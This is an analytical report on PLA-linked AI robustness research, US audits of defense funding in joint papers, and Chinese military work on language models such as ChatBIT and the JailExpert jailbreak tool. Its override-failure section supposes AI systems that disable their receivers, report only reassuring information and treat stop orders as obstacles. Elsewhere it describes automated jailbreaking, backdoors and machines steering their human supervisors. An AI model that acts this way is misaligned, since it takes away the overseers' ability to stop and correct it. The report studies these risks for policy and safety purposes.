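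Teams that cooperated well were usually also robust to mild disturbances, but as disturbances became stronger, normal performance predicted less about performance under attack. Robustness to disturbed actions did not carry over to disturbed observations, and robustness to a small disturbance of every agent did not carry over to a large disturbance of one. Jamming a whole drone swarm slightly may therefore be a poor test of what happens when an enemy badly deceives one drone. In 2023 the group reported that its belief method also resisted disturbed observations, although it had trained the method only against hostile actions. In 2025 it cited the same method as an example of robustness that did not carry over to observations, which is a good reason to test each threat separately.

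Li and colleagues raised cooperation by an average of 53%, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60% by choosing the best training settings for each task, without changing the algorithm. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers appear to have used the same tests to choose the settings and to report the improvement. The full study covered 18 simulated tasks and took about 230,000 hours of computing on a consumer graphics card, or 26 years. A PLA unit that wanted the same assurance for a new drone would need much more testing.

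The Beihang work is military-linked, but its papers list no military grants. The paper on beliefs lists one grant from the National Key R&D Program and four from the National Natural Science Foundation, and the 2025 study lists one from the foundation. The preprint on mutual information uses a format for anonymous review and lists no funding. The group mentions mostly civilian applications, such as traffic lights and power grids. Other researchers have taken up the subject, and *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) cites the group's attack, belief method and 2025 study.

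### Handing control to a person

None of the Beihang experiments includes a human operator. The robots receive a goal in training and no orders afterwards. Human control requires different research, and some of the clearest mathematics for it comes from work on driving.

*Human-Machine Shared Control Approach for the Takeover of CACC* (2024) concerns cooperative adaptive cruise control, a system in which cars exchange data so that they can follow one another closely. The method treats the driver as someone who always chooses the action that minimizes a known cost. The driver's action at each moment is then

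K × (state of the car) + P × (machine's command) + S

where K, P and S are numbers that the machine can calculate in advance. Suppose the car is one meter too far to the right, K is −0.5, P is −0.3, S is 0, and negative numbers mean steering left. If the machine does nothing, the driver steers −0.5. If the machine steers −1, the driver steers only −0.2, because the car is already moving left. A machine that knows K, P and S can therefore choose its own command to get the action it wants from the driver. The researchers see this as a way to guide a driver safely through a takeover.

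The same mathematics describes a machine that steers the person supervising it. This is a practical concern for the PLA. Probasco and colleagues found that it has asked companies for AI systems that support tactical decisions, including targeting. An officer who approves a strike has the final authority that the PLA's newspaper calls for, but the software may have determined which targets the officer sees, in what order and with what confidence scores. Jiang objected to "allowing AI to excessively affect war decisions", which a decision aid can do even when an officer makes every decision.

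The driving method also assumes that the driver and the machine have compatible goals. *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) relaxes this assumption. It models takeover as a game between a human, whose intentions are partly random, and an autonomous system. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. For vehicles with simple dynamics and cost functions, the paper derives formulas that give each side's best takeover strategy step by step.

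When the two sides' goals differ, Banik and Hovakimyan build a single function that captures the difference and still lets them compute the solution. They applied the framework to a vehicle following a path and showed how the takeover strategies changed between straight and curved sections. The method requires someone to write down each side's goals, which is reasonable for a car that has to stay on a path but much harder for a system whose aims came out of training and may differ from what its designers intended.

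Even a perfect takeover method needs an attentive person. A China Daily (2024) article on AI-guided weapons proposed that humans control the process and that interfaces give them regular updates. But if one operator supervises 50 drones and each refers a decision every ten minutes, the operator receives five decisions a minute. If each takes 20 seconds to judge properly, the operator has 100 seconds of work every minute and will soon start approving requests without reading them.

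Designers can reduce the load by limiting a drone before launch to a certain area, time and type of target. This bounded autonomy also works when jamming cuts the radio link. But the limits depend on the drone having accurate information. If an enemy feeds it false satellite-navigation signals, it may leave its permitted area while its instruments show that it is still inside.

### When an override fails

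In military use, control usually means that an authorized person can direct or stop a system. The word has a further meaning in alignment research, because a very capable system might act to keep people from stopping it. An override depends on the same conditions in both cases, but those conditions can fail for different reasons.

| Condition | Failure through an enemy or accident | Failure through the system's own aims |
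|---|---|---|
| The operator sees that something is wrong | Deceived sensors report a normal mission | The system reports only what will reassure the operator |
| The order arrives | The enemy jams the link | The system disables its receiver |
| The system obeys | A software fault or a hacker blocks the order | The system treats the order as an obstacle to its goal |
| There is still time | The weapon has already fired | The system acts before anyone would think to stop it |

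The failures in the middle column are familiar engineering problems. Better sensors, encrypted radios and a rule that a drone returns home when it loses contact all help. These measures depend on the machine carrying out the valid orders it receives.

That assumption can fail without malice. Suppose training gives a drone 10 points for reaching its target, and the operator recalls it on one mission in five, so it averages 8 points. If the drone could switch off its own receiver for a one-point penalty, its average would rise to 9, and training would favor doing so. The designer could also award 10 points for obeying a recall, but training would then favor provoking a recall whenever the target was hard to reach.

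A simulated soldier in StarCraft can't learn to cut off its commander, because the game has no action for doing so. Today's research swarms are equally safe in this respect, but only because their engineers gave them so few possible actions. A system that could rewrite software or manage its own communications would have more ways to cut off its commander, so showing that a stop command works on a narrower system would be weak evidence that it works on the more capable one.

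Research on hostile teammates is closer to alignment than the official statements are, because it assumes that part of the system may be working against the rest. Some AI safety researchers take the same approach to language models, designing safeguards meant to hold even if the model tries to get around them. But the Beihang methods would not transfer easily. They need most of the team to be honest, while engineers often put the same trained network in every robot in a swarm. If that network has learned the wrong aim, every robot has it, and there is no honest majority to detect the problem. Li and colleagues found that sharing one network often made teams less robust even to ordinary disturbances.

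Training a robot to resist deception can also make it less likely to obey orders. A robot that has learned to discount its teammates' behavior may also discount an operator's order if the order arrives through the same sensors and training never rewarded following it. Engineers can train the robot to follow orders, but it will then also follow orders forged by an enemy. Cryptographic signatures solve most of that problem by showing who sent an order, but they don't make a system with aims of its own carry it out.

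China's 2022 definition mentions weapons that learn beyond human expectations, which is the closest the official statements come to this problem. But it covers such a weapon only if the weapon also has no means of termination. A weapon with a working stop command therefore falls outside the definition, even though that command is least dependable in a weapon that has learned things its designers did not expect.

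## American defense money in papers written with Chinese defense laboratories

American investigators have done most of the large searches of funding acknowledgments in papers from Chinese defense institutions, looking for U.S. government support. They published three audits between September 2025 and February 2026. Only a few of the papers they describe are on topics close to AI security.

The U.S. House Select Committee on the CCP published the first audit, *Fox in the Henhouse*. The committee searched for papers that credited the Defense Department, since renamed the Department of War, and involved a Chinese institution.

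The second audit, by the business-intelligence company Strategy Risks, covered two state-backed AI laboratories. The Human Rights Foundation, which sponsored it, summarizes the audit in *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025), and NTD gives further figures in *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025). For the third audit, *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?*, Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026) counted papers that Americans wrote with laboratories they identified as official Chinese defense laboratories.

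| | House committee | Strategy Risks | Stoff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese partners | Any Chinese institution | Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute | 45 defense laboratories |
| Period | June 2023–June 2025 | 2020–August 2025 | January 2019–July 2025 |
| Papers | About 1,400, all crediting the Pentagon | About 11,000, of which about 3,000 had overseas co-authors | 1,793 with American co-authors, of which 313 credited U.S. agencies |
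| Headline result | Over 700 papers with defense-linked partners | 17 credits to U.S. agencies in the Shanghai institute's papers | $943.5 million in credited grants |

### Who counts as a defense partner

Later accounts often describe the House Select Committee on China's 1,400 papers as 1,400 projects, but the papers credited just over 300 Pentagon grants, and one grant can produce many papers. The committee's press release, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), puts the papers with defense-linked partners at about 800 and the funding at more than $2.5 billion. The report's lower figure is safer to cite because the report explains who counts as defense-linked.

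That broad definition includes the PLA, the Seven Sons, state-owned defense companies, defense laboratories and every university that SASTIND helps to run. Stoff and colleagues count at least 58 such universities, including Shanghai Jiao Tong, one of China's largest research universities. An American who picked partners at random from China's strong engineering departments might pick a defense-linked one half the time. The committee's share therefore doesn't show that either side sought the other out for military reasons.

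Stoff's counts depend heavily on which Chinese institutions he includes. For earlier testimony to Congress, he counted about 27,000 American papers written with Chinese institutions that belong to the military or support defense research. When he limited the search to designated defense laboratories, over almost the same period, he found about a fifteenth as many.

Even the narrow definition required judgment. The laboratory with the most American co-authors, Central South University's State Key Laboratory of Powder Metallurgy, accounts for 285 of the 1,793 papers and a quarter of those that credit U.S. money. China does not publicly call it a defense laboratory, but Stoff and colleagues found one Chinese-language paper that does and a 2019 web page on which the laboratory claimed to supply materials for "strategic weapons". Its director has also worked on research funded by the CMC's Equipment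 Development Department. Including it seems right, but the study's largest entry rests on Stoff and colleagues' assessment, not an official label.

The powder metallurgy laboratory and the next two on the list study materials, mainly for aerospace, and the fourth belongs to the nuclear weapons academy. Most of the House committee's examples also concern materials, electronics or explosives. The one closest to AI robustness is a 2025 paper on Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of a machine making a series of choices with uncertain results. Its authors came from Shanghai Jiao Tong, Beihang and two American universities. It acknowledged support from the U.S. Navy, the U.S. Army and NASA, and the Navy grant was for "Attack-Resilient Mission Planning for Swarms of Autonomous Systems".

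The committee treats the grant's title as a sign of the paper's military use. The grant's title may not describe the paper, as with Chinese grants. But the Navy was paying for research on swarms that survive attack, which Beihang's robustness group also studies.

### What the dollar total measures

Stoff and colleagues calculated the $943.5 million in the third audit by taking the grant numbers in the 313 papers, looking up each grant on the government's spending website and adding the full amounts. The money went to American institutions, and most of it may have paid for work that had no Chinese co-author, although Li (2026) wrote in *Chinese Defense Labs Exploit Nearly $1 Billion in US Research Funds* that it had gone into projects involving the laboratories.

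If a research center receives $20 million and its members publish 400 papers, two of them with someone from a Chinese defense laboratory, the method counts the full $20 million. Dividing the money equally among the papers would give $100,000 for those two. Such cases are common in the data. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, supplied 72% of the total, and many of its grants were for large multi-year centers or for computing facilities that researchers across the country share.

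Stoff and colleagues addressed this problem in the most extreme cases by leaving out $247 billion in contracts for running national laboratories and a $69.8 million Air Force fellowship program that a single paper credited. They note that their figure could also be too low because some grants had no public record and some authors don't name their sponsors. The figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the money spent on joint work.

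Of the 1,793 papers, 87 (under 5%) list Pentagon agencies as funders. Those agencies' grants come to $95.8 million, a tenth of the total.

### The paper with a DARPA grant

Accounts of the Strategy Risks study highlight a 2022 paper by MIT researchers and a Chinese laboratory, with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. They don't give its title, but the description fits *Ultra-compact nonvolatile phase shifter based on electrically reprogrammable transparent phase change materials* (Ríos, Du and colleagues, 2022).

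A phase shifter delays light by a fraction of a wavelength. Chips that carry light instead of electric current use phase shifters to direct it, because two beams in step reinforce each other and two beams half a wavelength apart cancel. Most phase shifters lose their setting when the power goes off. Ríos and colleagues put a thin film of antimony selenide on a silicon channel and heated it with electrical pulses. A very short, hot pulse melts the film, which cools into a disordered state, and a longer, gentler pulse recrystallizes it. Light travels through the two states at different speeds, and each state lasts without power.

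Switching the film shifts the light's phase by 0.09π per micrometer of film, so a half-wavelength delay, which is a shift of π, takes only about 11 micrometers. The team switched one device 250 times and found that another held its setting for 47 days. The uses they suggest include data switches, correcting manufacturing errors in chips, and computing with light. Light-based computing could one day run neural networks, but the paper is not about attacking or protecting them. According to NTD, Strategy Risks linked the technology to military reconnaissance, satellite surveillance and biometric monitoring, none of which is the paper's subject.

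The preprint by Ríos, Du and colleagues (2021) lists funding from a DARPA award for young faculty, an Air Force contract and Draper Laboratory, an American research organization. It lists no Chinese sponsor. The paper's connection to China is Qingyang Du, one of its 12 authors and a joint first author, whose affiliation is MIT in the preprint and Zhejiang Lab in the published version. Du most likely did the work in the United States and took a job in China before publication.

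If so, American defense money helped train a researcher whom Zhejiang Lab later employed, but there may have been no joint project. A ban on co-authorship would have removed the paper from the audit, but it would not have kept Du's knowledge out of Zhejiang Lab.

The Zhejiang provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba founded Zhejiang Lab in 2017, and the province gave it $1.25 billion between 2021 and 2023. According to the Human Rights Foundation, six of the lab's partners are PLA institutes. The Shanghai institute, which is separate from the better-known Shanghai AI Lab, has had a director from a state-owned defense electronics company since 2020.

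The study's other examples vary in strength. A 2024 paper by Zhejiang Lab and Carnegie Mellon University, with money from the U.S. Navy and the National Science Foundation, concerned software that tracks several objects through a video, which police could use directly. The foundation's release also describes AlphaTracker, a joint project of the Shanghai institute, as able to monitor "individuals in crowded or obscured settings". It omits that AlphaTracker is a tool for studying animal behavior, which NTD mentions.

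### Objections and replies

Tang and Klepper (2025), in *China and the US have long collaborated in 'open research'*, describe open research as a long-standing practice that now alarms some lawmakers. According to the House committee, some Pentagon officials still defend it. They argue that unclassified basic research should remain open, and a Beihang engineer can read a published paper whether or not a colleague helped write it.

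*From Ph.D. to PLA*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, argues that openness makes research easier to exploit. But if the danger lies in the published findings, ending co-authorship would hardly help, because the findings would still be public. A better argument is that collaborators also learn what never gets printed, such as which approaches failed and how to run the equipment. The committee obtained a document, attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, that credits a 12-year partnership with an American professor for advances in China's weapons materials. This is good evidence for the argument in metals research, but it applies less well to AI robustness, where teams often put their code and trained models online, as the *RobustART* team did.

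A shared paper doesn't prove that anything reached the PLA. Stoff and colleagues concede that co-authorship is a crude measure and reveals little about what the partners did together. Datenna, a company that sells data on Chinese institutions, tries to show a link in *Research Security with Chinese Entities Continues to Trouble U.S. Institutions* (2026). It reports that Beihang researchers co-wrote a Pentagon-funded paper in 2023 on searching for moving targets, and that in October 2024 Beihang won a contract from a state-owned defense company for software that recognizes targets in drone pictures.

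The sequence of events is weak evidence at best, because Beihang had already spent years studying how machines recognize vehicles. The 2023 paper was also about searching for a target, which is a different problem from recognizing one in a picture. A stronger test would compare universities that had American partners with similar ones that didn't.

Stoff and colleagues think such proof is unnecessary. They argue that a designated defense laboratory exists to find military uses for its research, so its partners must assume that it will look for them. This is a reasonable rule for a cautious funding agency, but their study assumes it and does not demonstrate it. A reader who rejects the assumption gets a count of joint papers but no measure of harm.

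Several of the investigators campaign for restrictions. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, introduced a bill alongside the 2025 report, and Stoff and colleagues urge Congress to pass it. Stoff and Eads also supplied data and software for the committee's audit, so the two audits do not independently confirm each other. The Human Rights Foundation paid for the Strategy Risks study under a program to expose the use of AI for repression.

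These interests don't make the counts wrong. Stoff and colleagues used a commercial publication database and public spending records, and listed every laboratory under all its known names, so a skeptic with access to the database can repeat the search. The campaigning more likely influenced which examples the investigators chose and how they described them.

### What the rules now restrict

Before the audits, Congress had used the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 to bar Pentagon-funded research in collaboration with institutions on the Pentagon's "1286 list", which includes Chinese research bodies with military ties. The House committee complained that this list was far too short and that the Pentagon still allowed basic research with companies on a separate list of Chinese military companies.

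Datenna reports that the department has since prohibited funding to companies on the second list, set up a shared record of risk reviews, and improved its monitoring of grants after it awards them. The prohibition may change little by itself because, as Strategy Risks points out, Chinese laboratories rarely receive American grants directly. They take part through co-authors whose universities hold the grants.

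Rules that depend on lists also don't cover unlisted institutions, and Datenna's table shows no U.S. listing for Central South University, which houses the laboratory at the top of Stoff's count, or for Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Beihang and NUDT are on both the Commerce Department's export-control list and a Pentagon list.

Moolenaar's bill, the SAFE Research Act, would go much further by denying federal science funding to researchers who collaborate with "foreign adversary-controlled" entities that pose a security risk, and Pentagon funding to universities that partner with such entities. Congress had not passed it by February 2026, when Stoff and colleagues were still calling for it.

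### Joint work on AI safety

The main Chinese partners of foreign AI safety researchers are close to the institutions that these audits count. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) called the emergence of the China AI Safety and Development Association a pivotal moment and expected how it handles geopolitical tensions to shape discussion of the risks of advanced AI. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the association's founding members include Tsinghua, Peking University and Shanghai AI Lab.

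Tsinghua and Peking University both have agreements with SASTIND, so they probably fall within the House committee's definition of the defense base. If so, a paper in which an American with a Navy grant and a Tsinghua colleague tested a language model's safeguards would count toward the committee's total. The current ban would block that paper only if Tsinghua or the laboratory involved was on the 1286 list. Under the SAFE Research Act, the American could lose federal funding if the government judged Tsinghua a security risk, whatever the paper's subject.

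Restricting partners is easier to enforce than restricting topics, and it makes sense for vehicle camouflage, where each side gains by fooling the other's detectors. It makes less sense for research on keeping AI systems under their operators' control, since an accident in one country could harm the other. But that research overlaps with research on attacks, because a jailbreak that helps one laboratory repair its model can help someone else attack it. Americans without federal grants could still work with Tsinghua, so the burden would fall mostly on university researchers.

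Neither the audits' headline figures nor Datenna's account shows how much joint safety work has stopped, because there is no record of projects that nobody started. Researchers who expect to appear in the next audit have a reason to avoid Chinese co-authors before any law requires it.

### Naming sponsors less openly

The audits give Chinese authors another reason to leave out a military sponsor, because investigators find papers through the affiliations and grants that authors disclose. Listing the university but not the laboratory also makes an author harder to find, without weakening the paper scientifically.

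Some of the concealment began before the audits. Only two of the 45 laboratories that Stoff and colleagues studied use the word "defense" in any English version of their names, and Joske described the same practice in 2019. More recently, the powder metallurgy laboratory replaced "national defense" with "strategies" in its Chinese description of its mission, which Stoff and colleagues believe it did to avoid foreign scrutiny. They also expect that China's merger of civilian and defense laboratories into one national system will make the defense laboratories harder to identify.

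Papers can leave out a defense laboratory's name, which makes it harder to measure whether the restrictions work. Stoff and colleagues expected joint papers to fall after years of warnings but found only a modest drop in 2024. *From Innovation to Weaponization*, a separate count by Strider, another company that sells such research, also reports a modest decline since 2019. If a count found 300 papers written by Americans with defense laboratories in one year and 270 the next, Americans may have written 30 fewer, or 30 papers may have stopped naming the laboratory. Counts of papers that credit Chinese military grants have the same weakness.

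## Language-model safety at military institutions and capacity for alignment

PLA researchers now work on language models too, some adapting them for military use and others looking for ways to break them. Both kinds of work are closer to alignment than research on vehicle camouflage is, because language models are general-purpose and their developers have usually trained them to follow some requests and refuse others. It is a separate question whether this work, or the earlier robustness research, helps anyone control much more capable models.

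### ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions

ChatBIT answers military questions and helps analyze intelligence from public sources. Its developers built it from Llama, Meta's open-weight language model, and described it in a Chinese-language paper in 2024. Sunny Cheung (2024) gave a detailed English account in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank.

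The paper has six authors. According to the technology news site EM360Tech, they include Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei of the Academy of Military Sciences, and academics from Minzu University and Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons. One of the two academy bodies involved is the National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology, which is probably another English name for the institute whose researchers design vehicle camouflage. The paper therefore has military authors, but Cheung doesn't mention who funded it.

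Accounts differ on the starting model. A Reuters report carried by the Taipei Times (2024) identifies it as Llama 2 13B, while Cheung calls it Llama-13B, which normally refers to the previous generation. Both models have 13 billion parameters, which was small by 2024 standards.

The team trained the model further on 100,000 records of military conversations, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. If each record had 500 tokens, they would total 50 million, or about 0.005% of the trillion tokens that Cheung says were in Meta's original training text. Nearly everything ChatBIT can do would then come from Meta's work.

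Cheung cites the ChatBIT paper in describing low-rank adaptation, an inexpensive way to adapt a model. Engineers leave the original weights unchanged and train a small addition to them. For a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix, which has 25 million weights, the addition might be the product of a 5,000-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-5,000 matrix. Together these have 80,000 numbers, about 0.3% as many. A small laboratory can afford this, but learns little from it about training a large model from scratch.

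The researchers evaluated ChatBIT with BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is a 20-word sentence that places an enemy brigade north of a river, an otherwise identical answer that places it south shares 19 of the 20 words. That answer scores well but misleads the officer who reads it.

ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another model built on Llama, on these scores and on sample questions about military subjects. Vicuna is a general chatbot, so this was an easy comparison to win. Cheung also mentions a claim that Vicuna reached about 90% of GPT-4's performance, which is not a measure of ChatBIT.

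Cheung describes no test of whether ChatBIT resists deception or admits what it doesn't know, and he mentions no check on whether the extra training weakened any safeguards in the original model. Qi and others reported in 2023 that further training can weaken safeguards even when nobody intends it. An army might accept this, since a model that refuses to discuss weapons is of little use to it.

Chinese defense researchers also use techniques that AI companies adopted for alignment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to favor the kinds of answers people preferred when comparing its outputs. Direct preference optimization trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate scoring model. According to Cheung, researchers have used human feedback to make language models behave like particular participants in military simulations. He cites a radar-jamming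 paper by employees of the state aircraft manufacturer AVIC when discussing direct preference optimization. In AVIC's simulation, a version of Llama 2 chose the jamming strategy, a second system carried it out, and reward scores rose by about 25% to 31%.

These engineers are practicing alignment in the modest sense of making a model do what its users want. Their techniques depend on the person judging the answers. An officer who can't tell a good jamming plan from a bad one that sounds good will reward both, and the problem gets worse as models' answers increasingly draw on knowledge the judges lack. Cheung's account does not suggest that defense researchers are working on this problem.

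### JailExpert

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2025) at NUDT present JailExpert, a program that automatically tests language models with jailbreaks, in *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants*. Known jailbreaks tend to stop working as developers update their models, and the team thought that existing automatic methods wasted effort by not using the results of earlier attacks. JailExpert therefore records past attempts and uses them when it tests another model.

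The team tested 110 harmful requests on three open Llama models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, two versions of GPT-4, and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On average, JailExpert got a harmful answer to 90% of the requests, compared with 73% for the best competing method. Both rates are based on several attempts at each request. An answer counted as harmful only if GPT-4 Turbo, which was also one of the models tested, gave it the maximum harm score. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so the 90% rate doesn't show how well current models would resist the attack.

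Wang and colleagues also tested existing defenses. The strongest, a separate model from Meta that screens requests and answers, lowered the attack success rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 96% to 62%. Three others lowered it by less than seven percentage points. The team concludes that current safeguards need urgent improvement and says it aims to strengthen them, but proposes no defense of its own.

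The result most relevant to alignment is that records of attacks on one model worked nearly as well for attacking other models as records from those models did, and in some cases better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models may share weaknesses because they have similar designs or safety training. If so, a company can't assume that its model is safe because it trained the model separately, and a developer who fixes one model may learn something useful about the others.

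Eleven of the 12 authors have NUDT addresses, and the twelfth is at Inner Mongolia University. The paper lists one grant each from the National Key R&D Program, the National Natural Science Foundation and Hunan Province. It therefore combines military staff with civilian funding, as do the four PLA papers on fooling cameras and radar.

Both the PLA and civilian developers could use such a program. The PLA has asked companies for AI systems that support tactical decisions, and it would want to know how an opponent might manipulate them. It could also use these skills against an enemy's language models, as counter-AI warfare. A civilian company could run the program on a new model before release. Because the paper is general and its code is public, it isn't evidence that the PLA favors any one of these uses.

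Seven of the researchers behind JailExpert also co-wrote a 2024 paper on model editing for language models that write code. Model editing corrects particular things a model has learned without retraining all of it. This is a more promising start for alignment than another jailbreak, because an engineer who finds a dangerous tendency in a model needs a way to remove it.

### Who publishes frontier safety research

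Concordia AI, an organization in Beijing, has tracked Chinese research on the safety of the most advanced models since 2023. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) covers papers with substantial Chinese authorship from April 2023 to May 2024. Nearly 15 papers a month appeared in the last six months, up from about six a month in the previous seven. Alignment was the most common subject, while interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, was much rarer.

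The report identifies 11 key research groups. To qualify, a group needed a researcher who was among the last two or three authors, where senior researchers are usually listed, on at least three of the papers. The groups are at Tsinghua, Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Fudan, Shanghai AI Lab, ByteDance and Microsoft's research laboratory in China, none of which is a PLA body.

However, at least six of the 11 groups are military-linked, because Tsinghua, Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong have two groups each and all three have agreements with SASTIND. The "military-linked" label means little here, since it covers everything those universities publish.

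The method would also miss some military work. Concordia AI left out autonomous weapons and most papers on smaller models, so the academy's camouflage papers and NUDT's radar papers would not have counted. A paper like JailExpert probably would have, because the report treats the robustness of advanced models to attack as a safety topic, but its senior authors would need two more such papers within the period for their group to make the list. The lack of a PLA group shows that the PLA was not a leading publisher in 2024, though its researchers may still have published scattered papers. Concordia AI released a new edition of the report in July 2026, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, so the 2024 counts are best read as a baseline.

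The China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, has no PLA member. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) and Tsinghua University list the same eight founding institutions: Tsinghua, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two state research bodies, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Center for Information Industry Development.

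Besides Tsinghua and Peking University, at least two members have defense ties. The Institute of Automation belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which signed its agreement with the Academy of Military Sciences in 2018. The Center for Information Industry Development belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also runs the Seven Sons. Singer and colleagues found that the center has an arm that provides testing services to the military industry and helps it turn joint military and civilian inventions into products. They were surprised to find the center in the association, since it has little connection to AI.

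The association does little research as a body, so these ties don't make it a channel for military research. As of June 2025, Singer and colleagues saw no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget, whereas the British institute had started with about £50 million a year. The association's main job was to represent China abroad. Its member institutions do the testing, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* names Shanghai AI Lab and the Academy of Information and Communications Technology as two that evaluate AI systems for risk.

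The security services are more visible in setting standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes the leadership of a new working group on AI safety standards, which first met in March 2026. The director of Shanghai AI Lab chairs the group, and none of its leaders comes from the PLA. One vice-chair comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and another from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which foreign analysts have tied to the Ministry of State Security.

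### The case that robustness research builds alignment capacity

The best evidence that robustness research transfers to language-model safety is that some people who worked on fooling image classifiers now test language models. Jun Zhu, for example, was on the Tsinghua team that had the CMC's 100-million-yuan project. In a later paper, his research group and RealAI tested whether altered images could mislead GPT-4V and Google's Bard. Concordia AI counts that paper as frontier safety research. The camouflage designers at Beihang have similarly moved to studying jailbreaks.

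It is hard to show that the military channel mattered. Zhu's team was already good enough to win Google's contest on adversarial examples, and the field moved to language models when they became important. Civilian grants could have supported the same people in making the same move. Neither example involves a researcher who left a PLA laboratory for a group that works on alignment. ChatBIT is better documented, but there the movement was toward the military, with university academics contributing to a PLA project that used an American model.

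Research methods support the argument more firmly, because their value doesn't depend on who funded them. Researchers at Beihang carried over habits from their work on images to language models, such as stating what an attacker knows and distrusting average scores. These habits are also useful in alignment, where an evaluator is right to suspect that a model will behave well on ordinary tests and badly on unusual ones.

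Backdoor research is especially useful for alignment because a model with hidden aims might behave normally until it has a chance to act on them, much as a backdoored model behaves normally until it meets its trigger. If either kind of model misbehaves in one situation out of a million, testers who try 10,000 random situations have only about a 1% chance of seeing it, so they need a way to search for the trigger or find the hidden behavior in the weights. Engineers who know how to find planted backdoors would have a head start on the harder problem of finding hidden aims.

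The known PLA papers cover camouflage, reflected light, radar and jailbreaks. Backdoors are the robustness topic closest to alignment, and civilian institutions are more visible in that research, at least in public. The Chinese backdoor work described by Concordia AI came from Peking University and WeChat, and researchers at Zhejiang University also study the subject. The PLA has a strong reason to take it up, because it builds on models that others trained, such as Llama, and those models could contain hidden backdoors.

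Access to large models used to be a serious obstacle and is now a smaller one, because Chinese companies release the weights of many of their best models, as Concordia AI noted in September 2026. A PLA institute can download these models and study them directly, whereas the NUDT team could test JailExpert on GPT-4 and Gemini only by sending requests and reading the answers.

Running a large model requires enough graphics-card memory to hold its weights. ChatBIT's 13 billion weights, at two bytes each, need 26 gigabytes and fit on one good card. A model with a trillion weights, about the size of some Chinese open models, needs 2,000 gigabytes, or 25 cards with 80 gigabytes each. Compressing every weight to half a byte reduces this to seven cards, which a well-funded civilian or military laboratory could obtain.

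Studying how a model acquires bad aims takes much more computing, because researchers have to train models repeatedly, changing one thing at a time. NUDT should not be short of computing power in general, since it built Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 to 2015. But that machine was designed for scientific calculation, and the JailExpert team's main experiments used small open models and commercial services. Companies such as DeepSeek train large models anyway, so they can study these questions as part of their normal work.

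Open publication could let military work help civilian laboratories even if no researchers move between them. The NUDT team put JailExpert's code online, and a company could add the jailbreaks that the tool generates to its refusal training data. The benefit may be brief because, as Wang and colleagues point out, jailbreaks go out of date. A paper that explained why models share weaknesses would stay useful for longer.

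Military secrecy also limits the sharing of alignment research more than camouflage research. The academy could publish a camouflage pattern because an opponent would eventually see it on a truck. A study of how a PLA decision aid misled its operators would probably stay secret because it would reveal a weakness in a system still in use. Cheung reports that Chinese security researchers build training sets partly from classified documents, which they could not release with a paper. The PLA might therefore learn a good deal about controlling its own models while the companies that train China's most capable models learn nothing from its work.

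### The case that it asks the wrong question

The main argument against robustness research transferring to alignment is that it deals with outside attackers, while the most serious alignment failures come from the model itself. JailExpert and Beihang's jailbreak tests measure only how often a hostile user can make a model misbehave.

Concordia AI, which runs a platform that evaluates the safety of advanced models, published a report in May 2026 on its first-quarter results titled "Misuse Safeguards Improve while Loss-of-control Safety Stagnates". Misuse safeguards protect a model from people with bad intentions, the problem that jailbreak research mostly addresses. If work on attackers automatically helped with models that escape their operators' control, the two would probably have improved together, so the title is some evidence that it doesn't.

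One quarter's results are weak evidence. Companies may simply have worked harder on misuse, since a chatbot that gives out dangerous instructions causes trouble for its maker today, while a model that evades supervision mostly doesn't yet. But this explanation still counts against the idea of transfer, because it means that progress on alignment depends on somebody deciding to work on it.

Several groups in China study alignment. Concordia AI's 2024 report describes a Tianjin University benchmark that tests language models for power-seeking, and work at Peking University on using weaker models to correct stronger ones. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, has since covered papers on "superalignment", the alignment of systems more capable than people (early 2025), papers on deception by AI (#21), and a paper that tries to measure the risk of AI agents copying themselves (#23). The PLA papers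 on cameras, radar and jailbreaks don't cover these topics. China's capacity for alignment research was therefore growing in civilian groups that did not need a military sponsor to start.

Official demand for such work is recent and uneven. In a report summarized in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that very advanced AI might escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. By September 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, China's AI regulator was also warning about loss of control. Neither organization is a military body, and a regulator's warning doesn't create a PLA research program.

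The best reply to the argument is that a skilled team can change its question faster than a new team can acquire the skills. JailExpert involved running large numbers of tests on a language model and judging the answers. The same team could give a model a task, tell it in half the trials that nobody is monitoring it, and check whether it behaves differently. The PLA also has a reason to want the result. According to its newspaper, the commander must have final authority, and a decision aid that hid things from the commander would undermine that authority.

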